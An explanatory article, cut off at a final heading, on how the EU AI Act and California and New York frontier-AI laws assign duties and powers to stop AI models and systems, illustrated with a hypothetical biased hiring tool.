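# Who decides to stop an AI model under current AI laws: providers, deployers and authorities

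## What stopping a model means and which laws are compared

Stopping an AI model means ending or limiting its training, its release, its availability to others or its use. A developer may want to stop a model because tests show that it can help someone make a biological weapon. An employer may want to stop a hiring tool because it rejects qualified women. Some legal rules require a company to stop a model once a stated condition is met, while others require it only to publish how it would decide whether to stop one.

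Four texts cover most of that range. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and was amended in July 2026. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) followed a year later. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, copies much of SB 53. An American company can be subject to several of these laws at once. The AI Act applies to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and the RAISE Act applies to the largest models if they operate even partly in New York.

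Stopping a model is different from stopping a system. The model is the trained component, in practice a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn inputs into outputs. The system is a product or service built on the model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Many systems can share one model, so withdrawing one system leaves the model running in the others, while cutting off the model disables all of them.

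### Who can do what

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, a software firm builds a recruitment tool on it, a bank uses the tool to screen applications, and a cloud company owns the machines everything runs on.

Before release, the decision to stop a model is almost entirely the developer's. The developer can end the training run, or finish it and not release the model. Its staff may already be using the finished model, for example to write code, and suspending that use is a separate act from withholding release. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act in 2026, also separates the two. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and covers risks from internal use under separate headings.

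After release, a developer's power to stop a model depends largely on how it distributed the model. If the weights stay on servers that the developer controls and customers reach them over the internet, the developer can cut off one customer or all of them, and the recruitment tool stops working whether or not the software firm agrees. If the developer published the weights for download, it can take down the download page but cannot stop copies that others have already downloaded. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined its central term, "full shutdown", as ending the training of a covered model and the operation of the model and all its derivatives, as far as the developer controlled them. The definition therefore excluded copies controlled by others. Recital 12 of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes a similar allowance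 in a narrower setting, a new ban on AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes. When users get round a system's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the system, "such as open-source releases".

A cloud company can switch off the machines a model runs on without the developer's help. It can also stop a downloaded copy that the developer can no longer reach, if the copy runs on the company's hardware. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer used to train or run models. The bill counted a cluster as large if its theoretical capacity was at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at that capacity, a cluster would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training above which the bill began to cover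 a model.

The software firm can take its recruitment tool off sale, disable it for existing customers or rebuild it on another model, but it cannot stop the model itself. The bank can do the least, because it can only stop its own use of the tool, which other banks can keep using.

The AI Act has its own names for most of these parties, defined in Article 3 and reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The developer is therefore the provider of the model, and the software firm is the provider of the recruitment system. The bank is a deployer, meaning an organisation or person that uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. A company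 that only rents out computing power fits none of the six roles that the Act groups under the word "operator". The US laws use the term "developer" for the company that trains the model. Under New York's law, a developer deploys a model by offering it to others, while the AI Act uses "deployer" for the customer who uses a system.

Article 3 also defines withdrawal and recall. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market, so it ends new supply but lets existing customers keep the tool. Recall affects those customers, because it covers any measure that aims to return the system to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. The two remain distinct for a program installed on the bank's own computers, but one change to the access rights can achieve both if the service runs on the provider's servers.

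Neither word applies to a model still in training. Under Article 2(8), the EU AI Act does not cover research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. By contrast, the first duties in SB 1047 fell on the developer before training started.

### Four ways to assign the decision

Being able to stop a model is a matter of technical control. The law adds an obligation, a permission or neither, and it can do so in four ways:

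- A duty to stop obliges someone to act once a stated condition holds. SB 1047 would have forbidden a developer to use or release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon.
- A power to order a stop enables an authority to make someone else act, and leaves it free not to. In the EU a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products, can order an AI system off the market.
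- A duty to be able to stop obliges someone to keep a working means of shutdown, with no obligation to use it. Under SB 1047 a developer would have needed the capability for a full shutdown before it began training.
- A duty only to disclose obliges a company to publish or report something and leaves the decision to the company. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk.

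In a statute, "shall" or "must" creates an obligation, and whoever fails to act breaks the law. "May" gives a choice, so an authority that knows of a dangerous system and leaves it on the market usually hasn't broken the law. The amended RAISE Act requires critical safety incidents to be reported and reviewed but leaves most of what follows to discretion. A developer must report such an incident, for example a loss of control over a model that causes bodily injury, within 72 hours. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services must then review the report. The office may pass the report to other agencies and "shall consider" passing it to the attorney general, which means it must consider the referral but need not make it. The attorney general may then sue for a civil penalty if the developer broke the Act.

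A negative turns "may" into a prohibition. Under section 1428 of the same Act, "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This is as strict as any "must", but a developer that has filed the statement and paid its fee does not breach it, even if its model is dangerous.

A duty to stop also leaves more discretion than its wording suggests, because someone has to judge whether the condition is met. Under SB 1047, the developer would have first judged what counted as unreasonable risk, and the attorney general could have challenged that judgment in court. A company that interprets such a condition in its own favor has something close to a choice, though it risks a penalty. An authority with good information and enough staff could well stop more systems using a mere power than companies would under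 a duty they interpret themselves. Still, a duty has one clear advantage: it binds the party likely to learn of the danger first, before any authority has heard of it.

### The laws and their dates

The laws define their scope differently. The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it falls under a listed use, such as recruitment, or a listed class of products, such as medical devices. It also regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as the basis for many systems, and it adds duties for the most capable, those with systemic risk. The American texts select models by the scale of training. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act keep the 10^26 threshold and reserve their heaviest duties for a large frontier developer, a company that has trained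 such a model and whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

| Law | Status in October 2026 | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: general-purpose models | In force | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems in listed uses | Enacted, most duties postponed | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems in regulated products | Enacted, most duties postponed | 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 |
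| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed, never law | Passed 28–29 August 2024; vetoed 29 September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Signed 29 September 2025; in effect since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Enacted, not yet in effect | Amendments signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |

Providers of general-purpose models had duties under the AI Act for a year before they could be fined, because the article on fines did not apply until August 2026. Providers whose models were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can now request documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines. National authorities supervise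 most other AI systems. Under the July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the AI Office alone now also supervises many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

The Omnibus also postponed most of the high-risk duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for recruitment tools and other listed uses would have begun to apply. According to the Omnibus's second recital, the duties were postponed because technical standards were late and the national bodies that supervise and certify systems were slow to be set up, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission had proposed to tie the new start date to its own finding that standards were ready. Cuatrecasas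 reports that Parliament and the member states' governments rejected this and fixed the dates in the law.

The postponed part of the Act includes the duties of providers and deployers to stop a high-risk system. Until December 2027, neither the software firm nor the bank has such a duty for the recruitment tool, though other laws may still require them to act. Under Article 111, the rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and Cuatrecasas adds that further units of the same type and model share the exemption. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and is not significantly redesigned could therefore remain exempt permanently. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. The postponement does not affect the Act's outright bans, most of which have applied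 since February 2025. The ban on sexual deepfakes applies from 2 December 2026.

SB 1047 never took effect, but its design is useful for comparison because it is the only American text compared here that combined a duty to stop a model with a duty to be able to stop it. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) argued that a test based on size and cost would miss small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and would burden large models even in harmless uses. He did not mention the shutdown provisions, and he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as a law that requires published frameworks and incident reports and protects whistleblowers.

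New York made a similar change within a few months. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The original prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version dropped this prohibition. Federal law could still override both state laws. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI rules, but Cooley noted that they stand until Congress or the courts act.

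## When companies in the EU must stop a high-risk AI system

Under the AI Act, a company that makes, sells or uses a high-risk AI system may have to stop it even without an order from an authority. A provider must act when its system does not meet the Act's requirements. A deployer must suspend its use of a system that may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Importers and distributors have narrower duties.

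None of these duties applies yet. Like the rules on human oversight, they are in the postponed part of the Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for recruitment tools. Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it should start to affect recruitment tools on the same day.

Suppose the software firm in the recruitment example is Canadian and starts selling its tool in the EU in January 2028. The tool sends each application to the developer's servers, where the general-purpose model runs, and ranks the applicants. An Irish importer brings the tool to the EU market, a reseller offers it to employers, and the bank, which is in Germany, uses it to draw up shortlists. In March the developer replaces the model with a newer version, and the tool starts giving low scores to people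 with long gaps in their work history. Some disabled applicants who have such gaps because they were ill or in treatment stop reaching the bank's shortlist.

### The provider

The European Commission's *Article 20* page sets out the main duty of the software firm, which is the tool's provider. A provider that considers, or has "reason to consider", that its system does not conform to the Act must immediately take the necessary corrective action. The duty therefore applies even if the firm has not concluded that something is wrong, as long as it has information that should have led it to that conclusion. If its support desk has received a dozen complaints from disabled applicants, the firm cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody connected them.

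Article 72 requires a provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's lifetime to check whether it still complies. This makes it even harder for the provider to remain unaware of a problem. The data may come from deployers or other sources. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, three months before the duties for recruitment tools begin.

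The condition in Article 20(1) is non-conformity with the Act's requirements, rather than harm. Those requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Recital 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, describes the most relevant one here, which is that providers of high-risk systems must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. If a tool screens out disabled applicants, that suggests those practices failed. The software firm could reply that it followed them properly and the bias appeared anyway.

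Article 20(2) separately covers a high-risk system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Once the provider becomes aware of the risk, it must immediately investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported the problem. It must also inform the market surveillance authorities and any certification body that approved the system. This paragraph does not itself require the provider to stop the system. It requires a report on "the nature of the non-compliance", so the drafters seem to have assumed that a dangerous system would also break the rules. If a dangerous system met every requirement, its provider would have to investigate and report, but the wording of Article 20 would not oblige it to withdraw the system.

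A provider with a non-conforming system can correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". The software firm could correct the tool by instructing the model to ignore gaps in work history, or by returning to the old version of the model if the developer still offers it. If the firm only withdrew the tool, the bank could keep using it, whereas disabling it would cut off every employer at once.

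Article 20 does not rank these options by the severity of the defect or require use to end while the provider repairs the system. A firm that chose a two-week repair over switching the system off would have to defend that choice as appropriate if an authority asked.

Whatever it chooses, the software firm must tell the reseller and, where applicable, the deployers, the importer and its authorised representative (the person or company in the EU that acts for a foreign provider). The list doesn't include the developer of the underlying model. The firm need not tell an authority unless the tool presents a risk.

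### Importers, distributors and representatives

Most of an importer's duties apply before the sale. Under Article 23, it must verify that the provider has carried out the conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements) and that the documents, the CE marking and the authorised representative are in place. If it has sufficient reason to consider that the system does not conform, or that someone has falsified the system or its documents, it must not place the system on the market until the provider has corrected the problem. If the system also presents a risk, the importer must inform the provider, the authorised representative and the authorities.

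Under Article 23, importers have no duty of their own to retrieve a system they have already placed on the market, but distributors do under Article 24. This is odd, because the importer is usually closer to the provider in the supply chain. A distributor that has reason to consider a system non-conforming must hold back further supply. It must also correct, withdraw or recall the systems it has already supplied, or ensure that the provider, the importer or another operator does so. It judges conformity "on the basis of the information in its possession", so it need not test the system itself.

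The reseller in the example can't rewrite the tool. Once it learns of the bank's complaint and has reason to consider the tool non-conforming, it can stop offering new subscriptions and press the software firm to fix the tool or disable it for existing subscribers. Because the tool presents a risk, the reseller must also immediately inform the authorities and either the provider or the importer.

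An authorised representative cannot withdraw a high-risk AI system, but under Article 22(4) of the AI Act it must end its mandate if it has reason to consider that the provider is breaking its obligations. It must also immediately tell the market surveillance authority why. This alerts the authority to a possible breach and leaves the foreign provider without the representative it needs to offer such systems in the EU.

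A firm that sells its tool directly to employers online may have no importer or distributor. In that case, only the provider and the deployer have a duty to stop the tool.

### The deployer

The bank must monitor the tool based on the instructions for use. If it has reason to consider that using the tool as instructed "may result" in a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26(5) requires it to suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

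This condition is easier to meet than the provider's, because the bank does not have to prove harm or decide which requirement the tool fails. A pattern of rejected disabled applicants should be enough, since the right to non-discrimination is one of the fundamental rights the Act protects. The condition covers only use that follows the instructions. If the bank caused the problem by ignoring them, it has already breached Article 26(1), which requires deployers to take measures to ensure they follow the instructions.

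Article 26(5) sets no duration for a suspension and no conditions for ending it, and the bank does not need an authority's consent to resume using the tool. The article also does not require the bank to reconsider people the tool has already rejected, although they may have claims under discrimination law.

Suspension ends only the bank's own use of the tool. The bank has no duty to warn other companies using it to screen applicants, such as a supermarket chain. Under Article 26(5), the bank's suspension can lead those companies to stop only through its notices to the software firm and the authority.

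The Act also treats financial institutions as fulfilling the duty to monitor if they comply with EU rules on internal governance. This exception mentions only monitoring, so the duty to suspend still appears to apply. But the governance rules may well not require a bank to check whether a hiring tool treats disabled applicants fairly, and a bank that doesn't check is less likely to find a reason to suspend the tool.

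### The stop button

Article 14 requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. These people must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits and to disregard or reverse an output. Under Article 14(4)(e), they must also be able to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For a recruitment tool, a safe state might be one in which pending applications wait for a human reader instead of being marked as rejected.

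The software firm builds this function, and the bank decides who may use it. Article 26(2) requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A recruiter who has to ask a committee before pressing the button arguably lacks the authority the Act requires.

Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do, but not when they must press the stop button. A recruiter who sees a strange rejection can override that result, halt the whole tool or do nothing without breaking Article 14. Article 26(5) sets the rule on when to stop, and it binds the bank, not the individual recruiter. If a tool lacks a way for overseers to halt it where one would be appropriate, it does not conform to the Act. The software firm would then have to correct or withdraw it under Article 20, even if the tool had never rejected anyone unfairly.

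### Who acts first, and how quickly

Suppose that on 20 March a recruiter at the bank notices that nobody who asked for adjustments on the application form, such as step-free access, has reached the shortlist since the beginning of the month. The duties would then follow in roughly this order:

1. The recruiter can halt the tool at once. The bank must suspend its use and inform the software firm or the reseller, as well as the authority.
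2. The software firm, now aware of a risk, must immediately investigate with the bank and inform the authority itself.
3. As soon as the firm has reason to consider the tool non-conforming, which may be on the day the bank's notice arrives, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and tell the other companies in the chain.
4. The reseller and the importer must hold back further supply once they have reason of their own to doubt the tool, and the reseller must see to the copies it has already supplied.

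No company has to wait for another before acting. The bank must suspend its use of the tool even if the software firm insists that it works perfectly, and the reseller must act on what it knows even if the bank has changed its mind.

A serious incident requires further notices. The Act's definition includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which a biased hiring tool could cause. The EU's Employment Equality Directive of 2000 forbids disability discrimination in recruitment, including the use of an apparently neutral criterion that puts disabled people at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify it. Scoring applicants lower for gaps in their work history could be such a criterion.

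If the bank identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the software firm first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under Article 73 the software firm must report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred as soon as it has established a causal link with the tool, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest dates run from the moment it becomes aware of the incident:

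- 15 days in the ordinary case;
- 10 days if someone has died;
- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that harms people in several member states.

If the firm learns of the incident on 20 March, it must report it by 4 April at the latest. The two-day limit might apply if employers in several countries use the tool. The firm may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The reporting rules apply to the bank if it cannot reach the firm.

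After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. If an investigation would alter the system in a way that might affect a later inquiry into the causes, the provider must tell the authorities first. The software firm therefore has a reason to disable the tool before repairing it, because a hurried patch could destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

Under this definition, discrimination is more awkward to report than a death, which is usually obvious. An infringement of fundamental-rights law is a legal conclusion, and a company that reports one comes close to admitting it. The bank and the software firm therefore both have a reason to describe the problem as a loss of accuracy. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on reporting by August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November, according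 to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

### When someone else becomes the provider

The provider of a system has the duty to withdraw it, and under Article 25 a different company can become the provider after the system has gone on sale. For example, if the reseller puts its own name on the recruitment tool, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's obligations, including corrective action under Article 20. The companies may allocate those obligations differently by contract. Without such a contract, the software firm is no longer the provider of the rebranded tool, but it remains the provider of the copies it sells under its own name.

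The reseller may then have to disable a tool that runs on somebody else's servers. Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate, and the Omnibus specified that this includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The list doesn't include switching the tool off at the reseller's request, although that may fall under the general duty to give reasonably expected assistance.

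A substantial modification has the same effect. The Act defines this as a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification. The retailer would become the provider of the altered tool and would need a new conformity assessment. If the altered tool then discriminated, the retailer would have to withdraw or disable it, and the vendor would only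 have to help.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist using the vendor's settings. Changing the cut-off can alter who gets rejected without any change to the code or training data. A change foreseen in the original assessment does not count as substantial, so providers have a strategic choice, as Schnurr points out. The more broadly a provider describes its tool, the more changes a customer can make before the duty to withdraw it passes from the provider to that customer.

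The same test applies to the developer's new model in March 2028. If the software firm's assessment foresaw new versions of the model, the change is routine. If it did not, and the new version affects the tool's compliance, the tool needs a fresh conformity assessment. Arguably, the tool does not conform to the Act until it has one. The software firm could then have to act under Article 20 before anyone at the bank notices an unfair rejection.

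A company can also become a provider by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If the bank licensed a general chat assistant and built its own screening tool on it, the bank would be the provider of that tool. Schnurr finds it much less clear what happens when a company gives every employee access to the assistant and the personnel department uses it to summarise CVs and compare candidates but still ranks them by hand. If this counts as a change of purpose, the company has the duties of both a provider and a deployer. Otherwise there is no high-risk system, and nobody has a duty under these articles to stop using the assistant, even if its summaries regularly leave out disabled candidates' achievements.

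Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. He also doubts that the rule suits AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, because an agent with access to a company's files might start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it.

If the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, it does not have to cooperate with a customer that does so anyway. That customer would have a provider's duty to correct or withdraw the system, but no right under Article 25(2) to the documents and access it might need to make the correction.

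### Who judges, and on what evidence

Each company decides for itself whether the condition for stopping has been met, and usually has a commercial reason to decide that it has not. If the system were stopped, the software firm would lose revenue and might owe its customers refunds, and the bank would have to go back to reading applications by hand.

The provider is the first to decide whether its system is high-risk. Article 6(3) lets it classify a system in a listed use as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task. A tool that ranks applicants is unlikely to qualify, because the exception excludes systems that profile people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give practical examples to help providers decide. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons,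 noted that the decision can affect obligations further along the chain. If a provider wrongly classifies its tool as not high-risk, its customers may not realise that they have a duty to suspend it. An authority can correct the classification only after examining the system.

There are still good reasons to leave the first decision with companies. Schnurr argues in *Rules for high-risk AI systems under the AI Act* that clearer rules can ensure that responsibility falls to "the actors best placed to manage risk". The provider knows how the system works and could disable it for every customer within minutes, whereas an authority would first have to hear of the problem and evaluate it. The provider can also choose a response that fits the defect. This matters when stopping the system would itself cause harm, as it might if hospitals depend on a system that is faulty for one group of patients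 but valuable for the rest.

The duties also overlap. The bank can suspend use of the tool without the software firm's agreement, and its notice brings the case to an authority, so the firm can't hide the complaint. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists early warning and timely corrective measures among the purposes of incident reports in the Commission's draft guidance. All of this depends on someone in the chain noticing the problem, which is the difficult part with a biased hiring tool.

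A recruiter who works from the shortlist rarely sees the people the tool left out. The bank often doesn't know which applicants are disabled, since many do not say so. It may also have too few disabled applicants to detect a bias. Suppose the tool normally shortlists 20% of applicants, and the new model reduces this to 5% for disabled applicants. Among 20 disabled applicants, the bank would then expect about one on the shortlist instead of four. But even without bias, one or none of the 20 would be shortlisted about 7% of the time. The software firm can see applicants at all ten employers that use the tool, while the bank sees only its own. If those employers had 200 disabled applicants in total, the same gap, with 10 shortlisted instead of 40, would almost never arise by chance.

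The Act gives the bank some help. The instructions for use must describe how the system performs for specific groups, though only "when appropriate". The tool must keep logs that help to identify risks. The bank must store these logs for at least six months if they are under its control, but the logs of an online service may be on the software firm's servers. The Omnibus also allows, but does not require, deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, including data on disability, to detect and correct bias. They may do this only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

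The low threshold in Article 26(5) partly compensates for the problem. One disabled applicant on the shortlist out of 20 proves little, but it is arguably enough reason to consider that the tool may be discriminating. A cautious bank would suspend use of the tool at that point, but a less cautious one could wait for better figures, and an authority would struggle to show that it had waited too long.

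A system can also become unsafe even if its provider changes nothing. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that uses two systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and the other uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. A routine update makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives figures outside the range its vendor tested, and may miss patients who are getting worse. Article 72 requires providers to monitor the interaction with other systems "where relevant", but the alarm system's vendor may not know about the update, and the vendor that made the update may have broken no rule.

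### The supplier of the model

In the recruitment example, the model's developer caused the problem by changing the model, but none of the duties described so far clearly applies to it because it is not the provider, importer, distributor or deployer of the recruitment tool. It has separate obligations as the provider of a general-purpose model, which the AI Office supervises, but Article 20 does not require it to restore the old version or cut off access to the new one.

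Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. In March 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that negotiators in the European Parliament wanted to extend the duties of cooperation to providers of general-purpose models. The final Omnibus added AI models to the components that Article 25(4) names. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

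A software firm could use the agreement to obtain advance notice of new versions, or the right to keep using the old version while it tests the new one. The Act does not require such terms. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) observes that the Act specifies little about what suppliers must share, except that it must enable the provider to comply. The AI Office may publish model contract terms, but their use would be voluntary.

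The software firm may not have a contract with the developer, because many firms use a model through a cloud company that hosts models from several developers, and their contract is with that company. An AI agent may also use a search engine or another web service while it runs, and the service's operator may never learn that the service has become part of a high-risk system. According to CERRE (2025), the Act "barely contemplates" intermediaries such as cloud and model platforms, although they could be pivotal for monitoring risk.

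The developer might still be responsible under Article 25, which makes any "other third-party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system its new provider. A developer that replaces the model underneath a hiring tool has arguably modified the tool, and would then have to correct or withdraw it. The developer would answer that it changed only its own model and had no particular hiring tool in mind. Schnurr treats the relation between changes to a model and the systems built on it as an open question, which the AI Office's forthcoming guidelines on modifications could address.

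There is a reasonable case for leaving the developer out. The fault may lie in how the recruitment tool uses the model, and a duty to stop the model whenever one system failed would disable every other system that uses it, possibly including thousands that translate letters or write code. Schnurr also warns that suppliers who find even the duty to share information uncertain or excessive may refuse to serve high-risk systems, which would leave patients, among others, worse off. His two papers belong to a CERRE series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in light duties for suppliers, although CERRE says its members bear no responsibility for the contents.

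That argument is weaker when the fault lies in the model. If the new version consistently marks down gaps in a work history, the software firm can repair its tool, but Articles 20 and 26 do not require the firm or the bank to tell the model's developer about the fault. A rival's hiring tool running on the same version may reject disabled applicants for the same reason, and it will stay in use until the rival or its customers notice or an authority steps in.

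## When authorities in the EU can order an AI system off the market

If a company refuses to stop a dangerous AI system, a public authority can order it to. Article 79 of the AI Act sets out the main procedure (full text on the European Commission's *Article 79* page). One national market surveillance authority starts the procedure, which can end with the system's removal from every national market in the EU.

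In the recruitment example, a German authority takes the case because the bank uses the tool in Germany. The AI Office would be in charge if the model's developer had also built the tool.

### What counts as a risk

Article 79 takes its definition of risk from the general law on product checks, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which also covers toys and machinery. Under that law, a product presents a risk if it could harm a protected interest "to a degree which goes beyond that considered reasonable and acceptable" for its intended purpose or in foreseeable use. For AI systems, Article 79 limits the protected interests to health, safety and fundamental rights.

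The German authority can act on potential harm, without waiting for a rejected applicant to win a discrimination case. The word "acceptable" is harder to apply, because every hiring tool misjudges some people and neither law specifies how large a gap between disabled and other applicants is unacceptable.

### The evaluation

An authority with "sufficient reason" to consider that a system presents a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. The bank's notice that it has suspended the tool would probably be enough. A rejected applicant can also prompt an evaluation, because Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the authority. The authority must pay particular attention to vulnerable groups. If fundamental rights are at risk, it must also cooperate with the national bodies that protect them, such as equality bodies.

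The authority can find out far more than the bank. Under Article 74 of the amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, it has full access to the tool's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and other tests have proved insufficient. The general product law also lets it demand data from operators, so it could ask all ten employers for their results and detect a bias that no single employer could prove.

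The software firm may not know why the new version of the model marks some applicants down. If the authority has made every appropriate effort to get information about the model but still cannot finish its investigation without it, the authority can ask the AI Office. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation as a whole.

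### The order and its deadline

If the tool breaches the Act, the authority must, without undue delay, require the relevant operator to bring it into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if a law on the product sets a shorter limit. Distributors and deployers are operators too, so the authority can order the reseller or the bank to act instead of the Canadian software firm.

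Before issuing the order, the authority must normally give the operator at least 10 working days to respond. If the case is too urgent for that, the authority can issue the order first, but it must then hear the operator as soon as possible and promptly review the order.

Under Article 79, the authority "shall" evaluate a suspect system and "shall" require action if it finds a breach, so it has less discretion than if the law said "may". It still decides whether it has sufficient reason to begin an evaluation, and whether to require a repair or a withdrawal. The general product law also requires authorities to set priorities according to risk, so an authority with few staff could deal with a faulty medical system before the hiring tool.

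An operator must take corrective action for every copy of the system it has made available in the EU. If the software firm obeys a German order by disabling the tool, it must also disable it for employers in France, even without a decision by a French authority. The firm may instead repair the tool and keep selling it.

### From one country to the whole EU

If the operator does not take adequate action in time, the German authority must take provisional measures. It can ban or restrict the tool on the German market, withdraw it or recall it. It must then notify the Commission and the other member states, explain the breach and the risk, and pass on the operator's arguments.

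The other states and the Commission have three months to object. If nobody does, the German measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must take their own restrictive measures without undue delay. If another state objects, or the Commission considers the measure contrary to EU law, the Commission consults the German authority and the operator. Under Article 81, the Commission must decide whether the measure is justified within six months of the original notification. If it is, every member state must restrict the tool. Otherwise, Germany must lift its measure. This suggests that a German ban stays in force until the Commission decides.

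Suppose the authority receives the bank's notice on 20 March 2028, evaluates the tool for three months and finds a breach on Monday 19 June. The table compares an urgent case in which the software firm obeys at once with two cases in which the firm refuses and each step takes the full time allowed.

| Step | Limit in the law | Firm obeys at once | Firm refuses, nobody objects | Firm refuses, a state objects |
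|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach found | None | 19 June | 19 June | 19 June |
| Hearing ends | At least 10 working days, unless urgent | Held afterwards | 3 July | 3 July |
| Order | Without undue delay | 19 June | 4 July | 4 July |
| Firm's deadline | At most 15 working days | 19 June | 25 July | 25 July |
| German ban and notification | Without undue delay | Not needed | 26 July | 26 July |
| EU-wide stop | 3 months without an objection, 6 months with one | 19 June | From 26 October | From 26 January 2029 |

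The shortest time from the finding to an EU-wide stop is therefore less than a day. The longest in the table is just over seven months, or more than ten months after the bank's notice. The process can take longer, because the evaluation has no deadline and "without undue delay" has no fixed length. A member state may also require its authority to apply to a court before using some of its powers.

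For practices that the Act bans outright, the limits are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision. If the notification were made on 26 July, the stop would extend across the EU from 25 August, or from 24 September if a state objected.

Authorities in other countries can act without waiting for the Commission. Under Article 11(9) of the general product law, they must presume that a product is non-compliant once one authority has decided so, unless an authority elsewhere has investigated and concluded the opposite. A French authority could use the German finding in July to begin its own procedure. The presumption makes its decision easier, but France still needs a separate order, which the software firm can contest.

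### Systems that comply, and systems with the wrong label

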